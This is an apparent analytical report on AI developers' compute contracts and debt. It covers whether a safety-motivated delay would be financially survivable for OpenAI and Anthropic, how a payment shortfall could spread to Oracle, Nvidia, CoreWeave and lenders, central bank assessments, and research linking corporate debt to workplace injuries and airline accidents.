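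The developer can use the idle chips for safety research. It can also use them to serve customers if it has unmet demand. Anthropic could not fill all of its research chips with customer work, because that would require about five times as many customers as it has now.

A developer that pauses training could rent out its idle chips, if its contracts allow that. xAI already rents chips to Anthropic, and Matsuoka reports that Meta is setting up a business to resell computing. Renting out chips works best when one developer pauses and its rivals carry on. If every frontier developer stopped training at the same time, they would all have chips to rent and few large customers to take them.

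### What OpenAI has promised to buy

Estimates of OpenAI's commitments vary widely because some count signed contracts and others count plans.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion. The total counts contracts at face value, including those that set only a maximum. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The Microsoft figure is consistent with the company's own accounts, in which OpenAI made up 45 percent of a $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

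OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September 2026, so the signed contracts equal almost 15 years of revenue at that rate. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue, so OpenAI must grow very quickly to pay for what it has ordered.

AIStockWire could not find cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, is partly cancellable. Anthropic has published many of its terms. Its signed contracts total $671.5 billion, about ten years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can end its large contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but a safety problem in one of Anthropic's own models would not count as a breach by the supplier.

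AIStockWire excludes data center leases because tenants often resell the space as computing, and counting both could count the same money twice. OpenAI's rent in Ohio would therefore be in addition to the $730.4 billion.

Letters of intent don't belong in such a total because the deals can shrink or fall through. Nvidia's letter for up to $100 billion ended in a $30 billion share purchase, and in November 2026 Microsoft reportedly dropped a letter of intent to rent up to 1.35 gigawatts of capacity from Nscale, a neocloud.

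In July 2026, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). It expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, about 77 percent, it would total roughly $760 billion over the five years. Spending on computing and infrastructure would then exceed revenue by nearly $100 billion, before staff and other costs.

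Most of the payments are not due yet. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* explains that take-or-pay charges usually start when a site is ready, and that a large site takes two to three years to build. As a result, many contracts from 2025 and 2026 will start to cost money in 2027 and 2028. Gradient Flow also cites an analysis of an OpenAI revenue plan in which committed computing spending peaks at more than twice revenue in 2027. The ratio would be lower if OpenAI beat the plan or construction ran late.

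### What OpenAI has cut or renegotiated

OpenAI once talked of spending $1.4 trillion by 2033. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion through 2030, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* describes as a sharp cut. Part of the difference comes from the shorter period:

| Plan | Total | Years covered | Average per year |
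|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pledge | $1.4 trillion | 2026–2033 | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The July plan brings OpenAI almost back to the pace of the earlier pledge. Stan warns that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out, so the real increase could be smaller.

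OpenAI has also given up several sites. In March 2026 it and Oracle dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports. They kept the planned 1.2 gigawatts instead of expanding to about 2 gigawatts, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial computing, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

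In April OpenAI paused a British data center project, blaming regulation and energy costs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also notes that OpenAI was limiting its spending before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI then left a data center deal in Norway, and Microsoft took its place (w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal*).

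These cuts show that OpenAI can change its mind about a site, at least before signing a binding contract. They are weaker evidence about the $730.4 billion it has signed for. OpenAI also had willing replacements. Microsoft took over in Norway, and Meta considered renting the extra space in Abilene. Replacements would be harder to find if the whole industry had too much computing capacity.

OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft is better evidence that it can reduce an existing obligation. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and in April 2026 the two companies capped the total at $38 billion, which could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so it had more reason to be generous than a landlord or a bank would. The cap also changes the cost of a delay. If a delay reduces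 sales, payments based on revenue shrink too, while take-or-pay charges stay the same.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, doubted earlier in the year whether the company could afford the infrastructure it had promised to pay for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*. By November she was saying that OpenAI would press ahead with its expansion (Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026)). That same week, OpenAI was discussing whether to lower its expectations for 2027 because candidates who favor limits on data centers had won in the American elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

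### A two-quarter delay at OpenAI

In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs on that measure were $20.9 billion. Suppose it delays a model for two quarters and cannot cut any of those costs. The table shows the result if revenue is 10 percent lower, and if it falls to the second-quarter level of $6.7 billion.

| Over two quarters | No delay | Revenue 10% lower | Revenue 33% lower |
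|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20.0 billion | $18.0 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Costs | $41.8 billion | $41.8 billion | $41.8 billion |
| Loss | $21.8 billion | $23.8 billion | $28.4 billion |

In the 10 percent case, the delay costs OpenAI $2 billion, which adds about 9 percent to the loss it would have made anyway. OpenAI currently loses $2 billion every 17 days. Even the harsher case adds less than a third to the loss.

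The adjusted loss is only a rough guide to cash. It excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay for the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and an operating loss can differ from the cash a company spends. The example also holds revenue at its third-quarter level, but revenue was growing fast, so a 10 percent loss in 2028 would be a much larger sum.

If the same delay cut Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, the company would still roughly break even and would not need investors to cover a gap. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion, so the lost revenue would wipe out nearly all of that profit if costs stayed the same. Over two quarters Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion of sales, more than OpenAI would in the 10 percent case.

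At Meta, a late model would do harm mainly if it made the company's advertising or its apps worse.

### Lost sales or lost investors

OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan. That is about $56 billion a year, or 28 times the $2 billion the delay would cost. The larger danger is therefore that investors stop supplying new money.

A lower share price would not be enough to cause this. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If it sells new shares, the buyers' part of the company is:

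share sold = money raised / (valuation before the sale + money raised)

To raise $56 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell 4.3 percent of the company. If the delay cut the valuation by a fifth, to $1 trillion, it would have to sell 5.3 percent. Even at half the original valuation, it would have to sell only about 8 percent. Existing shareholders would lose hundreds of billions of dollars on paper, but OpenAI could still pay its bills.

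OpenAI would be in serious trouble only if investors refused to buy at any reasonable price. In the analysis that Gradient Flow cites, the company runs out of cash in the first quarter of 2027 without new money. That looks early, given the $110 billion funding round it announced in February 2026 and combined losses of $21 billion in the second and third quarters. Amazon has paid the full $50 billion it promised in that round, including the last $35 billion ahead of schedule (Darth Sahara, *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, 2026). But deposits, equipment and the first large take-or-pay bills could use up cash faster than the losses suggest.

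Investors have already tolerated worse news than a 10 percent drop in sales. OpenAI missed revenue targets earlier in 2026. In October it reported annualized revenue $20 billion below the figure it had given investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The two figures probably counted sales through partners differently, but the correction was embarrassing. A month later OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

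A delay might worry investors more if they took it as a sign that OpenAI could not make its next model safe enough to sell, or that a rival had pulled ahead for good. It might worry them less if OpenAI could name the flaw and say when it would be fixed. A delay is also easier to manage just after a funding round, when a company can wait several months before raising more money, than during one, when it has to explain the delay to investors who have not yet signed.

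If investors did refuse, Gradient Flow thinks OpenAI would probably renegotiate its contracts or sublet computing capacity before defaulting. Both would be easier while chips are scarce. But if investors left because demand for AI had weakened, OpenAI would be asking its suppliers for easier terms at the same time as their other customers.

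## How one company's failure to pay would reach the others

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment manufacturers lent their customers the money to buy their equipment. A 1996 American law had opened local telephone service to competition, and hundreds of new carriers were building networks before they had many subscribers. Banks would not lend the carriers everything they needed, so the manufacturers competed to lend the rest. When the carriers began to fail in 2000, the manufacturers lost both loans and sales.

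### Lucent's loans to its customers

Lucent, then one of the world's largest telecom equipment makers, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to customers by September 2000. Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed about $3 billion, and Cisco about $2.4 billion.

One of Lucent's borrowers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Two years later, to meet its own sales targets, Lucent pressed Winstar to buy equipment Winstar did not yet need. By the spring of 2001 Lucent was short of cash itself and refused to lend more. Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April, owing Lucent about $700 million, and its business later sold for about $42.5 million. American courts ruled that Lucent had controlled Winstar closely enough to count as an insider, and ordered Lucent to return a $188 million loan repayment.

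Dozens of other carriers failed between 2000 and 2003. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, about an eighth of the roughly $28 billion it lost in those years. Most of the other losses came from the collapse in orders, which cut Lucent's revenue by more than half and forced it to write off equipment and close businesses. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk in 2001, and its shares fell from over $80 to less than $1. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, mostly by writing down companies it had bought, and went bankrupt in 2009.

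Investors in telecom shares and bonds also lost heavily, but no large American bank failed.

Nvidia has promised its customers more than Lucent did, even relative to its size. The table uses Nvidia's promises from August 2026, excluding shares it already owns, and its annualized revenue and profit from the quarter that ended in October.

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to customers and their landlords | $8.1 billion | About $190 billion |
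| Revenue per year | About $34 billion | $463 billion |
| Promises as a share of revenue | 24% | 41% |
| Profit per year | About $1.2 billion | $261 billion |
| Time needed to earn the promised sum | More than 6 years | About 9 months |

Nvidia could honor every promise out of less than a year's profit, as long as its profits held up. Lucent never had that option.

The customers differ too. Many of the new carriers had no other business, while much of today's spending comes from hyperscalers with large profits. In its November report, the Fed expects data center investment to overtake the pace of the 1990s telecom cycle soon, but notes that the hyperscalers' cash flow had, at least until 2026, reduced their need to borrow for it.

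The carriers also laid far more fiber than they could use, whereas customers were using almost all of Oracle's AI chips in the summer of 2026. But if demand fell, AI lenders would have worse collateral than the carriers' lenders had. Unused fiber was still good ten years later, and other companies bought it cheaply and built on it, while chips left idle that long would be close to worthless.

Lucent stopped supporting its customers when they most needed it, because the same slump hit both. Nvidia is far richer, but its profits also depend on the same market as its customers' income.

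### A $20 billion shortfall at OpenAI

Suppose that in 2028 investors stop buying OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI can pay Oracle only $40 billion of the $60 billion it owes that year. Both companies have reason to avoid a formal default. Oracle could accept late payment, take back some of the computing capacity and sell it to others, or sue.

Oracle still owes rent to the owners of its sites. It could probably get through a year like this by drawing on its cash and building less, so at first the site owners and the banks that lent to them would be paid in full.

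Nvidia would probably be affected sooner. If Oracle cut its building plans by $20 billion, and three quarters of that would have gone on computing equipment, its suppliers would lose $15 billion of sales. Even if Nvidia would have supplied all of that equipment, the loss would be about 3 percent of its yearly revenue at the October rate. No contract protects Nvidia from losing orders that Oracle has not yet placed, but other customers would buy the chips if they were still scarce.

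If OpenAI missed payments to Oracle but kept paying its rent on the Ohio campus, Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantee. If OpenAI became insolvent, it would probably stop making both payments.

CoreWeave also rents computing to OpenAI. A CoreWeave subsidiary whose cash exactly meets a required coverage ratio of 1.35 could lose 26 percent of that cash (1 − 1/1.35) and still make its loan payments. But any loss would immediately breach the covenant, and the lenders could then demand changes. For most of the loans, CoreWeave would have to add its own money, leaving it with less to repay its bondholders.

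Nvidia has also promised to rent about $36 billion of capacity if CoreWeave and other neoclouds can't sell it. In a severe slump it might owe all of that, plus the $42 billion from the earlier example in which OpenAI leaves the whole Ohio campus. If its $99 billion of shares in other companies also lost half their value, the total cost would be about $128 billion, or roughly six months of its current profit. The payments would be spread over years, but Nvidia would be earning less by then.

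Banks lend to nearly every company in this chain. They have financed sites, given Oracle a credit line and lent to the funds that make private loans. But the riskiest debt is mostly held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that mainly lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders, as Lichtenberg reports from the Fed's work. In the autumn of 2026, investors were already withdrawing more from business development companies than they put in, and some of these funds were limiting withdrawals. An investor who can't get money out of one fund may sell something else, so losses on data centers can lower the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI.

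| Link | Contract or expectation? | How trouble would pass along it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors to OpenAI | Mostly expectation | They decline to buy new shares |
| OpenAI to Oracle | Contract, with unpublished terms | OpenAI pays late or too little |
| Oracle to site owners | Contract | Oracle itself stops paying |
| Site owners to banks | Contract | The rent stops, or starts late |
| Oracle to Nvidia | Mostly expectation | Oracle orders fewer chips |
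| OpenAI's Ohio lease to Nvidia | Contract, capped at $105 billion | OpenAI defaults there and the landlord loses money |
| OpenAI to CoreWeave | Contract, partly cancellable | OpenAI pays less or cancels |
| Neoclouds to Nvidia | Contract, within limits | Nobody else rents the capacity |
| Lenders to the next borrower | Expectation | They charge more or refuse |

The effects of a missed payment would spread slowly from one contract to the next, because each contract has a payment date, a grace period and usually another party with cash that must pay if the first does not. Investors' expectations can change within a morning, as they did when Nvidia's shares fell on reports of the Ohio guarantee. Oracle might therefore find it harder to borrow months before OpenAI missed a payment.

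Share stakes also spread losses even when no company misses a payment. Lichtenberg points to a footnote in the ECB's analysis about "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon, which comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell, both companies would report lower profits without losing cash.

The spread of the damage would depend mainly on why OpenAI was short of money. If its customers had moved to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more computing capacity, and Oracle could probably rent them what OpenAI wasn't using. If customers everywhere were spending less on AI, Oracle would find few new tenants, chip prices would fall, and every borrower would need help in the same year.

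### What the central banks concluded

The Fed sees a benefit in circular financing as well as a danger. According to 龙, its November report says that large companies may be able to absorb losses in a downturn and so limit the effect on the wider financial system. But their exposure may then be much greater than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. The Ohio guarantee, for example, moves up to $105 billion of risk from a landlord's lenders to one of the world's most profitable companies.

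The Fed also found that America's biggest banking groups have nearly $1 trillion at stake in businesses linked to the buildout, including utilities, SPVs, private credit vehicles, companies that develop data centers and the big technology firms themselves. Much of it is probably safe, because a loan to Microsoft or an electricity company does not depend on OpenAI paying its bills. A 5 percent loss on the whole amount would be $50 billion, less than the $58.5 billion that JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. The banks could survive a loss of that size, but they would probably lend less afterward.

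EconoTimes reports that the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient. The Fed tests large banks' exposures every year, and its staff have also begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI boom to a disappointment.

In a survey of market participants by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 20 of 23 respondents (87 percent) named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 (50 percent) in the spring. Some respondents had AI-driven cyberattacks in mind, not debt.

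Fed governor Michael Barr's main worry is opaque financing, which he warned can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Lenders who can't tell which funds hold Oracle-backed loans may avoid all the funds.

The ECB compared the boom with the years before the 2008 crisis. Lichtenberg lists five similarities from its analysis: debt-like promises off the balance sheet, revenue that returns to the company that financed it, credit ratings that investors may not believe, loans that outlast what they paid for, and borrowing outside the banks. The ECB's economists write that circular deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider".

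Lichtenberg compares the hidden commitments with those of Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles it had set up. The ECB describes a slower bad scenario in which, if earnings disappoint, the debt for the AI buildout gradually appears on companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings worsen.

Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and they were in trouble within weeks when lenders refused to renew the loans. But holders of the Hyperion bonds can't demand their money back before 2049 just because they are nervous. The comparison with 2008 fits CoreWeave better, because it has $11 billion of principal due in 2027 and will need new financing to repay part of it.

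The ECB's total of over $4 trillion includes both Anthropic and its suppliers, so it probably counts some computing twice, once as Anthropic's promise to pay Amazon and again as Amazon's promise to pay a landlord. This makes the total a poor estimate of possible losses, but it is still useful for studying contagion because both promises depend on the same developer's revenue.

The ECB believes euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in the value of AI assets but could lose money through their links with investment funds and insurers. It considers the banks well placed to absorb shocks because they are profitable and have plenty of capital and cash.

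By May 2026 the ECB had simulated a severe shock to global private credit. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that direct losses at euro area institutions were "limited". Insurers and pension funds could lose more in a second round, as the prices of leveraged loans, junk bonds and shares fell.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on November 26. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The $4 trillion figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and the Bank stressed that it was potential exposure, not a loss.

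The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed's figure of 31 percent is higher because it counts more kinds of AI borrower and measures their share of a smaller market.

At the same time, the Bank of England announced lower capital requirements for British banks, which could let them lend another £175 billion (Radar Digital, *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements*, 2026). Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Since the Bank relaxed the rules, it presumably doesn't expect AI debt to endanger British banks soon, but if it is wrong, they would have less capital to absorb the losses.

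All three central banks were judging whether the financial system could survive a bust. Their confidence in the banks does not mean that OpenAI, CoreWeave or Oracle could pay their debts. After 2000, the banks survived, but Lucent's shareholders lost nearly everything.

### Credit tightens in October and November 2026

Hoffman (2026) writes in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were becoming more fearful and exasperated by mid-October. The change was clearest for companies that rely on a few AI customers.

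If CoreWeave's April bonds had five years left, the rise in their yield from 9.75 percent to 16 percent would have cut their price from $100 to about $80. Someone who bought $10 million of them in April would have lost about $2 million on paper, although CoreWeave had not missed a payment. Lenders also wanted high interest from Volta, and insuring Oracle's debt became more expensive.

Some arrangements also fell through, including Microsoft's reported plan to rent capacity from Nscale.

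Delays worry lenders because interest is due before a site earns rent. Developers usually borrow enough extra to pay the interest until the planned opening. On $1 billion of debt at 7 percent, each month of delay costs another $5.8 million in interest, so a six-month delay costs $35 million. The owner has to raise that money, and if it can't, the lenders must wait or take over an unfinished building.

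Loans for Project Jupiter in New Mexico had a much larger fall in value. If all $18 billion fell to about 90 cents on the dollar, the banks' paper loss was about $1.8 billion. They will recover it if the site opens and Oracle pays its rent. The price reflects the possibility that Oracle won't pay and the cost of waiting.

The fall in Oracle's 2055 bonds is harder to blame on construction, because bonds with such distant repayment dates lose a lot of value when interest rates rise. US government bond yields had risen considerably since the spring.

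The rest of the bond market was much calmer. In data that mostly ran to late October, the Fed found that the extra interest investment-grade companies paid over the government had changed little since its previous report, and that it had risen slightly for junk borrowers. For both groups, it was still below its long-term median. Oracle and OpenAI were still raising money in November. Lenders were still financing AI, but they were avoiding particular borrowers or charging them more.

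### Would suppliers rescue a customer?

An AI developer has less financial slack if the companies that might help it depend on the same revenue. Nvidia has ordered $279 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, and Oracle has signed leases, because both expect customers to keep buying. If OpenAI paused its expansion, both would have less money just when it might ask them for help, and investors would probably lower their valuations of all three companies together.

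Financial ties between companies can also give a customer more leeway, because a supplier may lose less by helping the customer than by letting it fail. CoreWeave's lenders relaxed their covenants when a site was late. Microsoft accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue, and Amazon paid the last $35 billion of its OpenAI investment early. They all gave up money or rights, or paid sooner than they had to, though none was rescuing a customer close to default.

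In purely financial terms, a supplier should help when:

cost of help < reduction in the chance of default × supplier's loss from a default

Suppose OpenAI needs $10 billion to get through a six-month delay, and the money would reduce its chance of default by 20 percentage points. A default would cost Nvidia $42 billion under the Ohio guarantee and $60 billion in lost profit on chip sales. Providing the money would reduce Nvidia's expected loss by 0.20 × ($42 billion + $60 billion) = $20.4 billion, so Nvidia should provide it even if it never gets the $10 billion back.

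If chips were still scarce, other customers would buy the ones OpenAI had ordered, and Nvidia would lose no sales. Nvidia's expected loss would then be 0.20 × $42 billion = $8.4 billion, too little to justify a $10 billion gift, though it might still lend the money or buy shares with it. Before 2028, when the first Ohio lease begins, the guarantee would give Nvidia hardly any reason to help.

Nvidia would therefore have the strongest motive to rescue OpenAI in a slump, when Nvidia could least afford to. Lucent was in that position with Winstar and chose to stop lending. Nvidia's profits are much larger than Lucent's were, so it is more likely to keep funding OpenAI, at least for a year or two.

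OpenAI also has several suppliers, and each would prefer that another provided the money to support OpenAI. If Nvidia put in $10 billion, OpenAI could use it to pay Oracle, whose lenders would benefit without contributing anything. Creditors sometimes solve this by all agreeing to wait for payment, but the talks take time, and a single landlord could hold out for the full amount.

In return for help, a rescuer might ask for larger chip orders, exclusive use of its products or control of a building, as *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* predicts for guarantors. A developer that accepted more take-or-pay contracts as a condition would get through the current delay but be less able to absorb another.

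Suppliers would also find it easier to support a three-month delay to fix a known flaw, with plenty of customers waiting, than an open-ended delay. OpenAI would have to persuade them that it could fix the flaw and that its customers would stay.

### Government support

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. Within hours she withdrew the remark and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But in October OpenAI had asked the federal government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The credit would lower building costs for qualifying companies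 but, unlike a guarantee, would not protect lenders if a borrower failed.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument if OpenAI loses to its rivals, but it doesn't cover a slump in which several developers, their landlords and their lenders are all short of money.

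Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, thinks the risk will end up with the US government, which took over the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. Feeley starts from an argument by Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, that AI developers face more legal liability than public markets can bear. Karp told CNBC that their only answer is "to go to the government and say, nationalise us, please". Feeley extends the argument to the private loans that fund data centers, because the collateral for those loans loses value so quickly.

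The argument is weaker when extended from liability for harm to lenders' losses. A liability for harm could be many times what a developer is worth, while a lender can't lose more than it lent. The government might also want OpenAI's models to keep running, for instance because federal agencies used them, without wanting to repay OpenAI's lenders. American bankruptcy law lets a company continue to operate while a court reduces its debts, so OpenAI's computers could stay on while its shareholders lost everything and its landlords accepted lower rent.

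Fannie Mae also differs from AI lenders in that investors had long assumed the government stood behind its debt, and a default would have disrupted home loans across the country. Nvidia's shareholders would pay the $105 billion Ohio guarantee. A bailout would be more likely if losses reached life insurers and pension funds, because their customers are voters.

Even a rumor of a rescue could lead developers to borrow more. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion at 8 percent and pays $8 billion a year in interest. If lenders expected a rescue and charged 6 percent, the same amount of new debt would cost $6 billion a year, leaving $2 billion for a bad year. But the developer could instead borrow about $133 billion and still pay $8 billion a year. It would then have no more spare cash than before and a larger debt to refinance.

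No developer could count on public money arriving before its rent was due. Since 2010, American law has barred the Fed from emergency lending designed to save a single company, so a rescue of OpenAI alone would need another federal program or a new law. In 2008, in the middle of a panic, the House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bank bailout, then passed a revised one four days later. Congress would probably take longer to help an AI company that had chosen to delay a product.

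## Does debt make companies spend less on safety? Evidence from other industries

A company that owes large fixed payments and can't count on a rescue may cut safety spending to make them. Economists have three main theories of how debt changes the way companies spend. Debt overhang and risk-shifting both suggest that an indebted company will be less careful, while the theory of debt as discipline suggests that interest payments can stop managers from wasting money or expanding recklessly. Researchers have since compared companies' finances with their injuries, accidents, product recalls and empty store shelves.

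### Three theories of what debt does

Stewart Myers described debt overhang in 1977. When a company owes a lot, its creditors may collect much of the gain from new spending, so its owners may refuse to pay for it even if it is worthwhile.

Suppose a chemical company must repay $100 million next year, when it has an even chance of being worth $150 million or $60 million. New safety valves would cost the owners $10 million and add $16 million to the company's value in either case by preventing leaks. If business goes well, the owners keep the $16 million. If it goes badly, the company is worth $76 million, still less than it owes, and the creditors take everything. The owners' expected gain is half of $16 million, or $8 million, which is less than the valves cost, so they don't buy them. Without the debt, they would buy the valves because they would keep the $16 million in either case.

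The owners pay for the valves only if:

(1 − chance of default) × benefit > cost

In this example, shareholders gain from paying for the valves only if the chance of default is below 37.5 percent. Taken at face value, default-insurance prices in late 2026 imply a five-year chance of default of about 22 percent for Oracle, which is below that threshold, and 63 percent for CoreWeave, which is above it. Debt overhang should therefore matter mostly for companies close to failing, or for spending that barely pays for itself. The creditors could also fix the problem by contributing $5 million to the valves, which would leave both sides $3 million better off, but getting hundreds of bondholders to agree is hard.

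Risk-shifting comes from a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. If a gamble succeeds, the owners of an indebted company keep what is left after paying the debt. If it fails, they lose only their shares, and the creditors bear the rest of the loss. Suppose a company that owes $100 million can choose between two plans:

| | Safe plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $110 million for certain | Even chance of $160 million or $30 million |
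| Average value | $110 million | $95 million |
| Owners' average share | $10 million | $30 million |
| Creditors' average share | $100 million | $65 million |

The gamble destroys $15 million of value on average, but the owners prefer it because it triples their share. Managers may not, since they could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. Lenders also try to prevent such gambles with covenants, like those that limit new borrowing and asset sales at CoreWeave's subsidiaries. Covenants protect the lenders' money, so they help the neighbors of a chemical plant only if an accident there would also make the loan harder to repay.

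In 1986 Jensen argued that debt can also do good. Managers often like to run a bigger company, so if they have more cash than good projects, they may spend the excess on growth for its own sake. Suppose a company brings in $100 million a year and has $60 million of good projects. If its managers spend the other $40 million on an expansion worth only $25 million, they waste $15 million. If the company owed $35 million a year in interest, it would have only $5 million left for the expansion and would waste about $2 million. If the expansion was dangerous, perhaps because the new plant would open before its staff had finished training, the debt would make the company safer.

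That result depends on what the managers cut. They could pay the interest by cancelling the training and keeping the new plant.

### Workplace injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked injury records from American workplaces to the accounts of the companies that owned them. The data cover 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. Injuries averaged about four a year for every 100 employees.

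Their explanation is simpler than overhang or risk-shifting. Training, maintenance and slower, safer procedures cost money now and pay off over years, so a company short of cash may cut them even though the cuts will hurt it later. Interest payments use up cash, and existing debt makes it harder to borrow more. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies with cash problems often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims".

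Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6 percent above the average rate. At a factory with 1,000 workers and 41 injuries a year, that is about two more injuries. The increase was 6.5 percent for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, and 7.7 percent in industries that rely heavily on machinery and buildings. These effects are modest, but the 5.6 percent increase is larger than earlier estimates of how much a union, or a safety inspection that ends in a fine, reduces injuries.

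Debt might not be the cause of the injuries. Companies with heavy machinery can borrow against it, and heavy machinery also injures people. Bad managers may both run up debts and neglect safety. Fast-growing companies, which would include most AI developers, need money and employ many inexperienced workers. Injuries also cost money, so they could lead to debt.

To deal with the first two problems, Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years, so that its fixed characteristics couldn't explain the result. They also adjusted for changes in each industry and state. Injuries rose after debt did and were unrelated to the company's future debt, so injuries probably weren't causing the borrowing. Worsening management could still produce the same pattern, and they warn against treating this part of the study as strong evidence of causation. In the same comparison, a company's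 cash holdings had no clear relationship with injuries, which fits poorly with their explanation.

They then looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared workplaces at those companies with similar ones at other companies.

| Event | Companies it affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Weak point |
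|---|---|---|---|
| American tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer when cash rises | Less certain when the comparison is within one industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more when cash falls | The two groups' injury rates were already moving differently |
| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil companies that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer when cash rises | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

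The percentages make the effects look larger than they were. The measured drop in injuries was about 2.4 percent, which Cohn and Wardlaw scaled up to match a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow. An increase of that size equals 14.6 percent of a company's assets, and the tax holiday gave the affected companies less than a third of that.

Even so, these events are much better evidence than the debt comparison. They affected largely different companies, so a hidden cause would have to produce the expected result three times. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt. There is fairly good evidence that a shortage of cash is the cause, and debt seems to make the shortage worse.

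Owners also bear some of the cost of injuries. A one-standard-deviation rise in injuries was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in the company's value. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost to the company at roughly $99,000 per injury, but they caution readers against relying too heavily on that figure.

### Airline accidents and lost bags

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. If an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher one year, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower the next. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

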